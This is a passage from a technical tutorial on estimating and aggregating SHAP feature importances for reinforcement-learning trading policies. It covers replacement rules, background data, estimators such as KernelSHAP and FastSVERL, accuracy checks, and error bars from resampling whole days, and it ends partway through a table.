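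The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the rules also give different importance values for inputs that a network barely uses. If the trader's margin were 3b + 0.05t, the global importance of t would be 0.05 under marginal replacement and about 1.23 under conditional replacement.

Conditional replacement is also hard to carry out. If the observation contains exact prices and volumes, the background data will probably have no other row that matches even a few of them. So the analyst has to estimate how the missing features are distributed given the known ones. This has to be done for every subset of features, and 10 features have 1,024 subsets. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) lists two software packages that produce conditional importances. Neither provides confidence intervals with established guarantees, which the paper aims to supply.

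For reinforcement learning, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) propose a shortcut in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. They train a second network to predict the policy's action probabilities from observations with some features masked. The full probabilities can't be recovered from a partial observation, so the network's best prediction is their average, v(C). In a small code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states, the network's mean squared error fell below 0.01.

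The error was higher when the training data was recorded while the agent was still learning and following earlier policies. Giving more weight to recorded actions that the final policy would be likely to take reduced the error, but it was still higher than with the final policy's own data. Most trading policies have continuous states, which Beechey and Şimşek say remain a challenge because recorded experience covers them only sparsely.

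### The case for intervening on inputs

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is the right choice in the first place. They distinguish real-world features from the numbers entered into a program. In the market, trade flow and the queues may influence each other or have a common cause. Inside the program, the only causal relationship that matters is that the inputs determine the output. Setting one input to a chosen value doesn't change the others, so they should keep their usual distribution, as they do under marginal replacement.

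*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed for correlated features. I think this is too strong as a general claim, since whether credit for indirect influence is a flaw depends on the question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both the conditional and marginal approaches. The causal argument does clarify that a marginal SHAP value measures the effect of setting an input, averaged over the values of the others, but it doesn't make the network's response to an impossible order book any more informative.

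Chen and colleagues tested both rules on two tasks and got opposite results. The first used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them, in order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is close to a foregone conclusion, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is

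coefficient × (feature value − average feature value)

which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average. The test still answers a practical question, since an applicant who wants a different decision has to change something the model uses.

In the second task, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes because it could give credit to those the model had left out. But the aim here was to learn about biology, and the model was only a tool for that.

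For a trading policy, marginal replacement suits questions about the network itself. If a data feed starts sending wrong values for t, the trader with a margin of 3b will place the same orders as before, which is consistent with its marginal bar of zero. Conditional replacement suits questions about how the policy's orders relate to the market. A competitor who sees only t can predict, 90 per cent of the time, which side this trader favours, and this relationship shows up in the conditional bar. The conditional chart can therefore show importance for inputs that the trader does not rely on.

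Most readers of an importance chart want to know which features the policy uses, so marginal replacement is the better default, with linked features such as quotes and spread grouped together. Many existing charts already use this method, whether or not this is stated. Beechey and colleagues found in 2023 that earlier reinforcement-learning studies had applied the SHAP package directly to policies and value functions, which implicitly treated the features as independent.

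### Calm days, volatile days and other traders

The analyst also has to choose the background observations, which determine what the explained observation is compared with. Merrick and Taly prove that a marginal SHAP value is an average of simpler ones, each comparing the explained observation with one background row.

Suppose a policy's margin is 3b − 0.5r, where r is the recent price range in cents, so the policy leans towards selling when prices are volatile. On average, r is 2 on a calm day and 10 on a volatile day, while b is 0 on both. For a decision with b = +1 and r = 6, the margin is 0.

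| Background | Average margin | SHAP value of b | SHAP value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Volatile day | −5 | 3 | +2 |

The price range counts as a reason to sell in the first row and a reason to buy in the second. Both are correct, because a range of 6 cents is high for a calm day and low for a volatile one.

Global importance can change just as much. Suppose r is 1 in half of the calm day's decisions and 3 in the other half. Its importance is 0.5 against a calm background, well below b's 3, but 4 against a volatile background, which makes r the top feature. Most of that value comes from the difference between the two days, so it does little to explain why the policy bought at some moments of the calm day and sold at others.

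The choice of comparison group also changes explanations outside trading. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explain the predicted mortality of a 74-year-old man. Against the general population, his age and sex stand out. Against other older men, sex no longer matters, age matters less and physical activity matters much more. Merrick and Taly explain why a model rejected a loan applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, credit score, income and debt ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When they used only accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03.

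An analyst who wants to know why the policy bought instead of selling could use the rows in which it sold as the background. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to fit the contrast. A background of all recorded decisions also implies a contrast. *Do not explain without context* (2021) compared a loan applicant with all customers and with those who had repaid, and the two explanations were similar because most customers had repaid. Similarly, if a trading policy holds 90 per cent of the time, a chart based on all its decisions mostly compares each order with holding.

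A single reference row makes the comparison explicit, but each feature needs a meaningful reference value, and *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) discusses the difficulty of finding one. Zero is a natural reference for inventory, but an ask price of zero makes no sense. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports drastically different SHAP values for the same linear model when the background changes from one row of zeros to 100 random rows. With a single reference, a feature also gets no credit when its value equals the reference value. When Chen and colleagues used an all-black image as the reference for an image classifier, black pixels got little credit even where they looked important.

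Using many rows avoids this if there are enough for a stable average, but the average can hide large effects. For one prediction of hourly bike rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 bikes, against 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. Its attributions were positive in some comparisons and negative in others, so they mostly cancelled out. Time of day could look just as unimportant for a trading policy that buys more at noon than in the morning but less than near the close.

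Another option is to avoid distant comparisons. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) varies the features slightly around the observation being explained and measures how much fixing each one reduces the variation in the output. The result doesn't depend on how the model behaves far from that observation. But it measures only the amount of variation, so it can't show whether a feature favoured buying or selling. By default it also varies each feature independently, which can still push a bid above the ask when the spread is narrow.

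Background data recorded from a different policy can be the most misleading, because features such as inventory depend on how the trader trades. Suppose a policy trades back towards zero inventory, with a margin of −q/100 when it holds q shares. If the background comes from a trader that holds about 500 shares on average, the policy's average margin over that background is about −5. When the policy holds no shares, its inventory then gets a SHAP value of about +5, which looks like a strong reason to buy. The value would be zero if the background came from the policy's own history, where inventory averages zero.

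## Computing the attributions and checking their accuracy

Once the analyst has chosen an output and a replacement rule, every SHAP value is exactly defined, but calculating it exactly often takes too much computation. A feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and 20 features, the number used in a simulation in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), have 1,048,576. The policy network also has to run once per background row for each coalition. With 100 background rows, explaining one decision takes about 100,000 runs for ten features and about 105 million for 20.

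Grouping features reduces the computation. Treating the bid, ask and spread as one player instead of three, for example, leaves a quarter as many coalitions to evaluate. But an observation with 40 separate features has about a trillion coalitions, so the analyst has to estimate the SHAP values from a small sample of them.

### KernelSHAP

The general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee proposed, KernelSHAP, turns Shapley's sum into a regression. For one recorded decision, it works like this:

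1. Draw a random coalition C of known features.
2. Copy the observation once for each background row. In each copy, keep the known features and overwrite the others with that row's values.
3. Run the policy on all the copies and average the explained output, such as the buy-sell margin. This average is v(C).
4. After many coalitions, fit a linear model that predicts v(C) by starting at v(∅) and adding one coefficient for each feature in C. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

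The regression gives the Shapley values only if the coalitions have the right weights. For n features, the weight is

weight(C) = (n − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size |C|) × |C| × (n − |C|) ]

With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight 70 times smaller. An estimator can sample coalitions in proportion to these weights and then fit an unweighted regression. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the fit must match both exactly. The coefficients must therefore sum to v(F) − v(∅).

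For the two-feature trader, the coalition values were 1 with neither signal known, 2 with only one known and 4 with both. The coefficients must therefore sum to 4 − 1 = 3, and the regression finds the pair that comes closest to predicting 2 for each signal alone. That pair is 1.5 and 1.5, which matches the exact Shapley values even though the linear model predicts 2.5 for each signal alone instead of 2.

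By default, the SHAP software package evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature. With up to 11 features, this covers every coalition, so only the background data is sampled. With 20 features, it covers about 0.2 per cent of the coalitions, and explaining the 390 decisions of one trading day with 100 background rows takes about 81 million runs of the network.

Another default can distort a chart more. Since version 0.47.0, the package's KernelSHAP function keeps only the top ten features in each explanation. If the policy has 30 features, at least 20 of them get a value of zero at each decision, whether or not the policy uses them. To include every feature, an analyst can set this number to the full feature count.

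Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied how quickly the estimates converge. They found that nearly all of the error is random variation between runs, and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many coalitions. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original on their four datasets, so the original is the better choice.

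Evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement made the original estimator about nine times faster on average. The complement contains exactly the features that the coalition leaves out.

### Permutation sampling and gradients

Permutation sampling averages each feature's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which the players can queue, instead of all of them. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) calls this the most straightforward way to approximate Shapley values.

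The SHAP version runs through each feature order forwards and backwards. One such pass gives exact values if the output contains no interactions among three or more features. The two-feature trader has only two orders, so a single pass covers both and gives the correct value of 1.5 for each feature.

Trading rules can easily involve three features. Suppose the margin is 8 when the queue signal b, the trade signal t and a third signal q are all positive, and 0 otherwise. Each signal is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The average margin is 1 with no signal known, 2 with one known to be positive, 4 with two and 8 with all three. By symmetry, each signal's SHAP value is then 7/3, or about 2.33. One pass through the order b, t, q and then in reverse gives average contributions of 2.5, 2 and 2.5, so t looks less important only because it was in the middle. Averaging over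 more random orders shrinks this difference toward zero.

*From Kernel to Permutation Estimator* (Chen, 2023) compared these estimators on a reinforcement-learning agent that bids for online advertising. The results below are for eight features, 800 background rows and 200 explained decisions. Accuracy is 100 per cent minus the average relative difference from the exact values.

| Estimator | Accuracy | Run time |
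|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 1 h 13 min |
| Permutation | 94% | 4 h 25 min |
| KernelSHAP | 88% | 7 h 4 min |

At this size, both approximations were slower than the exact calculation. KernelSHAP's 12 per cent error is also odd, because eight features have only 254 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. Its run time rose about 20-fold between four and eight features, close to the 18-fold rise in coalitions, which suggests that it evaluated all of them. If so, the error must have a source other than sampling coalitions, possibly randomness in the bids. That would be another reason to explain a policy's logits or probabilities instead of its sampled actions.

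Gradient-based estimators use the network's internal computations. One kind follows a straight line from a background row to the explained observation and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, passes contributions backwards through the layers, treating each unit as linear between its activations for the background row and the observation. Both are fast, but they need an output with useful gradients, such as a logit. The code of the chosen action lacks them because it jumps from one value to another.

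The straight-line method doesn't always reproduce Shapley values. If the margin is x²y and both features rise from 0 to 1, raising either one alone leaves the margin at 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The straight-line method gives 2/3 to x and 1/3 to y. For features that can only be +1 or −1, the line also passes through values that never occurred in training.

### How many background rows are enough

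Run time grows with the number of background rows, so analysts usually want the fewest that still give accurate attributions. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of using fewer rows on six simulated control tasks (a lunar lander and five walking or swimming robots). They recorded ten episodes of each trained agent and reduced the data to 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 background rows, either by random sampling or with k-means, which groups similar rows and replaces each group with its average. They then ran KernelSHAP on 1,000 observations and repeated each run five times.

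With sampled rows, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, so going from 1 row to 100 cut it about tenfold. The table gives the errors at 100 rows, estimated from the fitted curves, in standard deviations of the agent's action.

| Task | Features | 100 sampled rows | 100 cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
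| Hopper | 11 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

Clustering did better in every task at this size, and its error fell faster with more rows in every task except Ant. Clustering took tens of seconds, while computing the SHAP values took hours.

However, these errors measure the distance from the same method's results with 1,000 rows, not from exact values, so they leave out any error that both runs share. Clustering also helped least in the three tasks with the most features. If the experiment used the default number of coalitions, part of the remaining error in those tasks would come from sampling coalitions, and adding background rows would not reduce that part.

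Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that even five background rows suffice, since the error is well below the spread of the SHAP values. That may be enough to tell large bars from small ones, but not to rank two similar features. For Chen's bidding agent, however, cutting the background from 800 rows to 80 reduced KernelSHAP's accuracy from 88 to 62 per cent with sampling and to 67 per cent with clustering, although relative errors look large when the true values are close to zero.

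### Why market data may need more

A walking robot repeats much the same movement, so a few rows can represent most of what it does. Market data often has heavy tails, so rare, extreme observations account for much of the average. Suppose a burst of trading adds 200 to the margin in one row out of 200 and nothing in the others, so the true average is 1. A random sample of 100 rows has a 61 per cent chance of missing every burst and averaging 0. If it includes one burst, the average is 2. No sample of this size gets close to the true average, and even with 1,000 rows the estimate is typically off by about 0.4.

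This is less of a problem when the explained output is a probability, because no single row can move it by more than 1. Rows from the same day are also not independent. A thousand rows from one calm day give little information about volatile days, so the analyst should draw rows from many days.

A cluster centre is an average of several order books and may not itself be a possible order book. Averaging preserves sums and differences, so the spread still equals the ask minus the bid, but it does not preserve ratios. Suppose one book has 300 shares at the bid and 100 at the ask, and another has 100 and 900. Their imbalances are 0.5 and −0.8, which average −0.15, but their average volumes are 200 and 500, which imply an imbalance of −0.43. The centre's imbalance is therefore inconsistent with its volumes even before KernelSHAP mixes its values with those of another row. Rounding each value to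 the nearest recorded one doesn't fix this. It is safer to use the real row closest to each centre and weight it by the size of the cluster.

### FastSVERL: learning to predict the attributions

KernelSHAP estimates the SHAP values for each decision from scratch. FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek proposed in 2025, instead trains networks that can produce the SHAP values for any observation in a single forward pass. It uses conditional replacement, so it can give credit to an input that the policy ignores.

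The first network is the one described earlier, which predicts the policy's action probabilities when some features are masked. A placeholder works here because this network, unlike the policy, learns during training what the placeholder means. Its loss is the average of

[ π(s, a) − predicted v(C) ]²

over visited states s, actions a and random coalitions C. The second network, the Shapley model, takes a state and an action and outputs one number φ(i) per feature. Its loss is the average of

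[ v(C) − v(∅) − sum of φ(i) over the features in C ]²

with coalitions drawn in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. This is the same regression, but one network now learns the coefficients for all states at once. Its outputs don't automatically sum to the right total, so FastSVERL divides the discrepancy equally among the features afterwards.

Beechey and Şimşek compared the Shapley model with exact values in the small code-breaking game and found that its mean squared error also fell below 0.01. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 would mean a typical error of 0.1, or ten percentage points, which is large compared with many SHAP values. Errors in the first network carried over into the second.

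They then tried versions of the game with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states. The first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the Shapley model 0.7 to 0.8 million, and neither number clearly increased as the game grew. In a separate grid test, the amount of training needed depended mainly on the number of states and very little on the number of features. These results are encouraging for large observations, but they show only that training converges, not that the Shapley values are accurate. As the researchers point out, the Shapley model can fit the first network perfectly and still explain that network's mistakes.

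A variant drops the first network. For each coalition, it picks one recorded state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. This halved the training time in the small game and worked as well as using exact coalition values. The variant would be harder to use with order-book data, where exact matches are rare.

### Checking the numbers

The easiest check is to repeat the calculation with new random seeds, drawing new background rows as well as new coalitions. If two features swap places between runs, the chart doesn't support ranking one above the other. Covert and Lee suggest adding coalitions until the largest standard deviation of any SHAP estimate is below, say, 1 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP values. If the values run from −1 to 2, the standard deviation should be below 0.03.

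Averaging over more decisions does not cancel the errors in individual SHAP estimates, because global importance is the mean of their absolute values. If a feature's true SHAP value is always 0 but each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the feature's global importance will be about 0.08 however many decisions are averaged.

Repeated runs can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all use the ten-feature default, but a comparison with exact values can reveal the error. The analyst can hold all but ten features fixed, calculate the exact SHAP values of those ten, and run the estimator on the same reduced problem. KernelSHAP would evaluate all 1,024 coalitions by default, so the analyst has to limit the estimator to fewer. Otherwise, the test gives no information about its accuracy with 40 features.

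The third check replaces the policy with a rule whose SHAP values are known, and leaves the rest of the code and data unchanged. A linear rule will expose mixed-up columns or a reversed sign, but it is an easy test for KernelSHAP, which itself fits a linear model. The rule that needs three positive signals is a harder test. Under marginal replacement, eight coalitions are enough to calculate its exact values against the real background data, and every other feature should get zero.

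Features that should get a SHAP value of zero must still vary in the data. Chen multiplied one feature by zero and confirmed that its SHAP value was zero. But the feature was then 0 in every row, so replacing its value with one from another row changed nothing, and its SHAP value would have been zero however the agent used it.

Many analysts also check that the SHAP values add up to the output minus the average output. With most of these estimators, passing this check is only weak evidence that the values are accurate, because KernelSHAP imposes the total as a constraint, and in permutation sampling the steps from the empty to the full coalition always add up to it. For example, the single pass that gave 2.5, 2 and 2.5 had the correct total of 7.

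FastSVERL's correction has the same effect. Suppose a policy has a margin of 3b and ignores t, and an untrained Shapley model outputs zero for both features. When b is +1, the correction gives each feature 1.5. The total of 3 is right, but the true values under marginal replacement are 3 for b and 0 for t. A wrong total is still a sign of a mistake, such as comparing SHAP values for a logit with a probability. For FastSVERL, the size of the discrepancy before the correction is more informative than the corrected total.

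## Averaging over recorded observations and actions

For N explained decisions, the global importance of feature j is

I(j) = [ |φ(j, 1)| + |φ(j, 2)| + … + |φ(j, N)| ] / N

where φ(j, n) is the feature's SHAP value at decision n. The SHAP package uses this average for its standard bar chart. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten machine-learning developers, and all ten used this kind of ranking somewhere in their work. The result depends on which decisions are in the sum and what the analyst explained at each one.

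### Which decisions to include

The explained decisions, like the background data, should come from the finished policy's own trading. Suppose the margin is −q/100, as before, where q is the number of shares the agent holds, and the average inventory is zero. If the agent is typically 50 shares long or short, the inventory bar is 0.5. If the observations come from another trader who is typically 500 shares long or short, the bar for the same policy is 5.

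Dwarakanath and colleagues ran each trained policy for 500 test days, or 195,000 decisions, but don't report how many of these decisions went into the importance chart. Explaining all of them using KernelSHAP, with the 20 features and 100 background rows from the earlier example, would take about 40 billion runs of the network. Analysts therefore usually take a random sample, as Engelhardt and colleagues did with their 1,000 observations.

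*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that the common practice of dropping features with small bars can be wrong even when the bar is exactly zero. For a small trading example, suppose b (the queue signal) and t (the trade signal) are each +1 half the time and −1 otherwise, they agree in every recorded decision, and the margin is 2t + bt − 1. In the recorded data bt is always 1, so the margin equals 2t. Under marginal replacement, b gets a SHAP value of 0 at every recorded decision. But if t is positive and b turns negative, the margin falls from 2 to 0 and the agent no longer prefers buying.

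To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that every combination of values can appear. In the example, b's bar rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if a feature's average over the shuffled data is small, removing the feature would have little effect on the output over those data. Shuffling also produces more order books that could not occur, so it is better suited to checking a feature before dropping it than to making the main chart.

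### A dataset made mostly of holds

With a dataset of observations and actions, the analyst can explain the same output in every row, such as the buy-sell margin, or explain the action taken in each row, using the buy logit where the agent bought and the hold logit where it held. The two approaches can produce very different feature importance charts.

Suppose the buy logit is 2b, the sell logit is −2b and the hold logit is 5.4 + 2s, where b is the queue signal and s is the spread signal, +1 for a wide spread and −1 for a narrow one. The two signals are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The agent then holds about 90 per cent of the time. If we explain the logit of the action taken, the absolute SHAP values are 2 for b and 0 for s in each trade, and 0 for b and 2 for s in each hold. Averaged over all rows, they are about 0.2 for b and 1.8 for s. The spread appears nine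 times as important as the queue, mainly because nine rows in ten are holds.

Using fixed outputs removes this effect. The buy-sell margin is 4b, so the importance is 4 for b and 0 for s. The trade-against-hold contrast is −5.4 − 2s, so the importance is 2 for s and 0 for b. The two charts show that the queue (b) determines the side and the spread (s) determines whether the agent trades.

Even with a fixed output, an average over all rows mostly reflects minutes in which the agent placed no order. The mix of rows can also differ between policies. For example, Dwarakanath and colleagues found that their agent held more often when trade data arrived late.

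One response is to balance the dataset. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) explained a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. In their data, 8.8 per cent of patients died. They first balanced the background data so that half the patients in it had died, then balanced the explained patients in the same way. The second step alone changed the rank of 11 of the 21 variables.

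To test the rankings, they trained new models on only the top few variables and measured how well each model separated patients who died from those who survived, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the top three variables, balancing raised the score from 0.733 to 0.747, and nearly all of the improvement came from balancing the background. Balancing the explained patients as well changed the score by at most 0.005.

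The test also measures how well variables predict death, which is different from how much the original network uses them. For a trading policy, averaging over a balanced dataset also describes a mixture of trades and holds that the agent never produces. Reporting separate averages for trades and holds avoids this.

### Why the average uses absolute values

SHAP values measure departures from an average, so positive and negative values tend to cancel when averaged. In the two-feature trader's table, the four SHAP values of b average zero, although b clearly matters.

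Under conditional replacement, each feature's positive and negative SHAP values cancel exactly if the explained decisions also serve as the background data. The average of v(C) over all decisions then equals the average output whichever features are in C, so adding a feature doesn't change that average. In the road-sign example from Beechey and colleagues, distance contributes −0.25 to the predicted return at the first sign and +0.25 at the second, so its contributions average 0 and their absolute values average 0.25.

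Squaring SHAP values also prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but it gives large contributions more weight than taking absolute values does, which can change the feature ranking. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis name the mean absolute value and the mean square as the two most common ways to turn SHAP values into a global measure (*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, 2026).

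### Identical bars for different policies

Taking absolute values removes the direction of a feature's effect. When the bid queue is longer, a policy with a margin of 2b buys and a policy with a margin of −2b sells. The two policies choose opposite sides at every decision, but both have a bar of 2 for b.

The average also hides how features combine. Let q be the sign of the agent's inventory, and let b, q and t be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose one policy has a margin of b + q + t and another has a margin of 2bq + t. In the first, each feature's SHAP value equals its sign. In the second, SHAP splits 2bq equally between b and q, so each gets bq, which is also +1 or −1. Both charts therefore have three bars of length 1.

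The table gives the margins when recent trades came mostly from buyers (t = +1).

| b | q | Margin b + q + t | Margin 2bq + t |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 (buy) | 3 (buy) |
| +1 | −1 | 1 (buy) | −1 (sell) |
| −1 | +1 | 1 (buy) | −1 (sell) |
| −1 | −1 | −1 (sell) | 3 (buy) |

The first policy follows the imbalance whatever its inventory, and a longer bid queue raises its margin by 2. The second follows the imbalance when it owns stock and goes against it when it is short. When the four cases with t = −1 are included, the two policies prefer opposite sides in half of all observations.

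Some features have no overall direction. A policy might buy after any large price move, up or down, so the price change is important but neither high nor low values consistently favour buying. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove with a similar example that the most important feature can have a slope of zero in a straight-line model fitted to the output. About 56 per cent of the top-ranked features had no clear direction in their simulated data, which deliberately included such features. On seven real datasets, the share ranged from 0 to 36 per cent. Scatter plots of SHAP values against feature values can show the sign that a bar chart leaves out.

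### Rare but large effects

Suppose feature A has an absolute SHAP value of 0.1 in 90 per cent of minutes and 2 in the other 10 per cent. Its global importance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. Feature B always has an absolute value of 0.3, so it ranks higher. But A might be what makes the agent sell its stock during a price crash, when its contribution is nearly seven times B's.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) warn that a single average mixes up how large an effect is and how common it is. In their model of mortality risk, many medical tests have little effect on most people but a very large effect on a few, so a feature with low global importance can still be decisive for an individual.

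Other summaries rank A first. The square root of its mean squared SHAP value is 0.64, compared with 0.3 for B, and its maximum is 2. The SHAP documentation suggests sorting by the maximum to find features with a high impact on individual cases. But one unusual row can determine the maximum, especially if that row is a data error.

Okeson and colleagues compared four ways of summarising SHAP values on a model that predicts whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. Capital gains had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.73, and weekly working hours had 0.43. But capital gains were among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people, compared with 34 per cent for working hours. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute value, but a few extreme cases raised them to second by range (the highest SHAP value minus the lowest).

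Seven of the developers then saw all four rankings. They became less certain about what the model had learned, as the researchers had hoped, but they worried about how long the comparison would take. It takes little work to add to a trading chart the share of decisions in which each feature has the largest absolute SHAP value. If A and B were the only features, the shares would be 10 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B, so the reader could see that A's bar comes mostly from a few minutes.

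### Adding up lagged features

A trading policy often takes the same quantity measured at several times as input, such as the bid volume now and a minute ago. Readers usually want a single bar for bid volume in the importance chart, so the analyst has to combine the importance values of the lags.

Suppose the policy responds to the change in bid volume. When the current and previous volumes are high and equal, the current volume might contribute +0.5 to the margin and the previous volume −0.5. Adding these SHAP values before taking the absolute value gives 0, while adding their absolute values gives 1. The first result is the right measure of how much the volume history moved this decision, because an unchanged queue gave the agent no reason to act. The second measures how strongly the network responds to the individual inputs. In either case, the analyst then averages the result over all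 decisions.

Taking absolute values first also inflates the importance of quantities with many lags, because it adds up their estimation errors. In the earlier example, random error alone gave an irrelevant feature a bar of about 0.08, so twenty such lags would have a combined bar of about 1.6. Adding the lags' SHAP values before taking absolute values would reduce this to about 0.36 if the errors are independent.

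Published methods differ on the order. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) combines features with similar meanings, or with SHAP values that vary together, into one feature. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting features in patient data, averages each feature's absolute SHAP values, then takes the mean within the group. In the bid-volume example this gives 0.5, a third answer. Taking the mean keeps a group's bar from growing with its number of lags, but a group with one useful lag and 19 irrelevant ones then gets a very small bar.

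Grouping can also reveal importance that is split among many features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out that a set of highly correlated features may reach the top ten as a group even if none of them does alone. This matters most for lagged features, which tend to be strongly correlated.

A cleaner option is to treat all the lags as one player from the start, as with the bid, ask and spread. *groupShapley* (2021) does this and also suggests splitting a time series into chunks and treating each chunk as a player. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) combines the two ideas by making each player a group of variables over a stretch of time.

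The value of a group player can differ from the sum of its members' SHAP values. In the earlier rule that needs three positive signals, each signal's SHAP value was 7/3, so two of them sum to about 4.67. If those two signals form one player, its value is 4.5, because the group gets half of the three-way effect, while the two signals as separate players would get a third each.

Dwarakanath and colleagues give their policy several minutes of quotes and trades, but their chart shows only one bar each for quoted volume and traded volume. Quoted volume ranks first. Because they don't say how they combined the lags, readers can't tell how much of its lead comes from the number of inputs its bar combines.

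### Combining several outputs

An agent that chooses both an order side and a half-spread has at least two sets of SHAP values, in different units. Engelhardt and colleagues divide each importance by the standard deviation of its output before averaging over the A outputs:

I(j) = [ I(j, 1)/σ(1) + … + I(j, A)/σ(A) ] / A

Here I(j, a) is the importance of feature j for output a, and σ(a) is that output's standard deviation. Suppose σ is 2 for the buy-sell margin and 0.5 cents for the half-spread.

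| Feature | Importance for margin | Importance for half-spread (cents) | Plain average | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.30 |
| Volatility | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.45 |

Normalising reverses the ranking. The plain average has no clear meaning, because recording the half-spread in dollars instead of cents would change it. The normalised average doesn't depend on the units, but it gives every output equal weight, even one that hardly varies. If the half-spread had a standard deviation of only 0.01 cents, a feature that typically moved it by 0.008 cents would get a normalised importance of 0.8 for that output.

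For the order side alone, it's simpler to chart the two contrasts separately. Both are differences between logits, so neither needs rescaling.

### Error bars from whole days

A bar's length depends on which days are in the sample. Whitehouse and colleagues report that no method existed for putting confidence intervals on the mean absolute SHAP value, and they derive one. Much of their work deals with estimating an unknown relationship between features and an outcome, which isn't necessary for a policy network, because the analyst can run it directly. But their method assumes independent rows, as do the standard errors that Kim and colleagues use for a feature's direction.

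Minutes from the same trading day violate this assumption. The 30-minute momentum at 10:31 shares 29 of its 30 minutes with the momentum at 10:30. Inventory carries over from one decision to the next, and a volatile morning affects hundreds of rows.

A simple model shows how much this matters. If the absolute SHAP values of any two minutes in the same day have a correlation of ρ, and different days are independent, then taking m minutes from each day multiplies the variance of the average by

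1 + (m − 1) × ρ

compared with independent rows. With 390 minutes a day and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is about 40, so a full day is worth about ten independent minutes. The next table assumes this correlation and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the absolute SHAP values.

| Days | Minutes per day | Rows | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 390 | 3,900 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.052 |
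| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.022 |

Treating the 3,900 rows as independent would give a standard error of 0.008, more than six times too small. Nearly quadrupling the rows from the same ten days barely reduces the actual standard error, but spreading 1,000 rows over 100 days cuts it by more than half without any extra SHAP computation.

The analyst can get an error bar without estimating the correlation by resampling whole days:

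1. From the D recorded days, draw D days at random, allowing repeats.
2. Pool all the explained decisions from the drawn days and recompute every feature's global importance.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

None of this requires computing new SHAP values. To compare two features, the analyst should record the difference between their bars in each draw, because a volatile day may lengthen both bars.

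Suppose feature A's large values all occurred on one volatile day out of ten. Resampling single minutes gives a range of about 0.27 to 0.31, which looks precise. Resampling whole days gives 0.10 to 0.67, because some draws leave out the volatile day and others include it three times. We therefore can't tell from these data whether A ranks above or below B. Even the wider range is rough because it relies on one volatile day, and the real solution is to record more days.

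Unlike simulated days with separate random seeds, real days often aren't independent, because volatile days tend to come in runs. Resampling blocks of several consecutive days is therefore safer with real data. The error bar also covers only one trained policy, so it doesn't measure how the chart would change if the agent were trained again.

### Separate averages by action and market condition

The most useful improvement to the standard chart is to split it. The SHAP package can already draw separate bars for different groups of rows. If the 10 per cent of minutes in which feature A matters are the minutes in which the agent trades, the split looks like this:

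| Decisions | Share | Importance of A | Importance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
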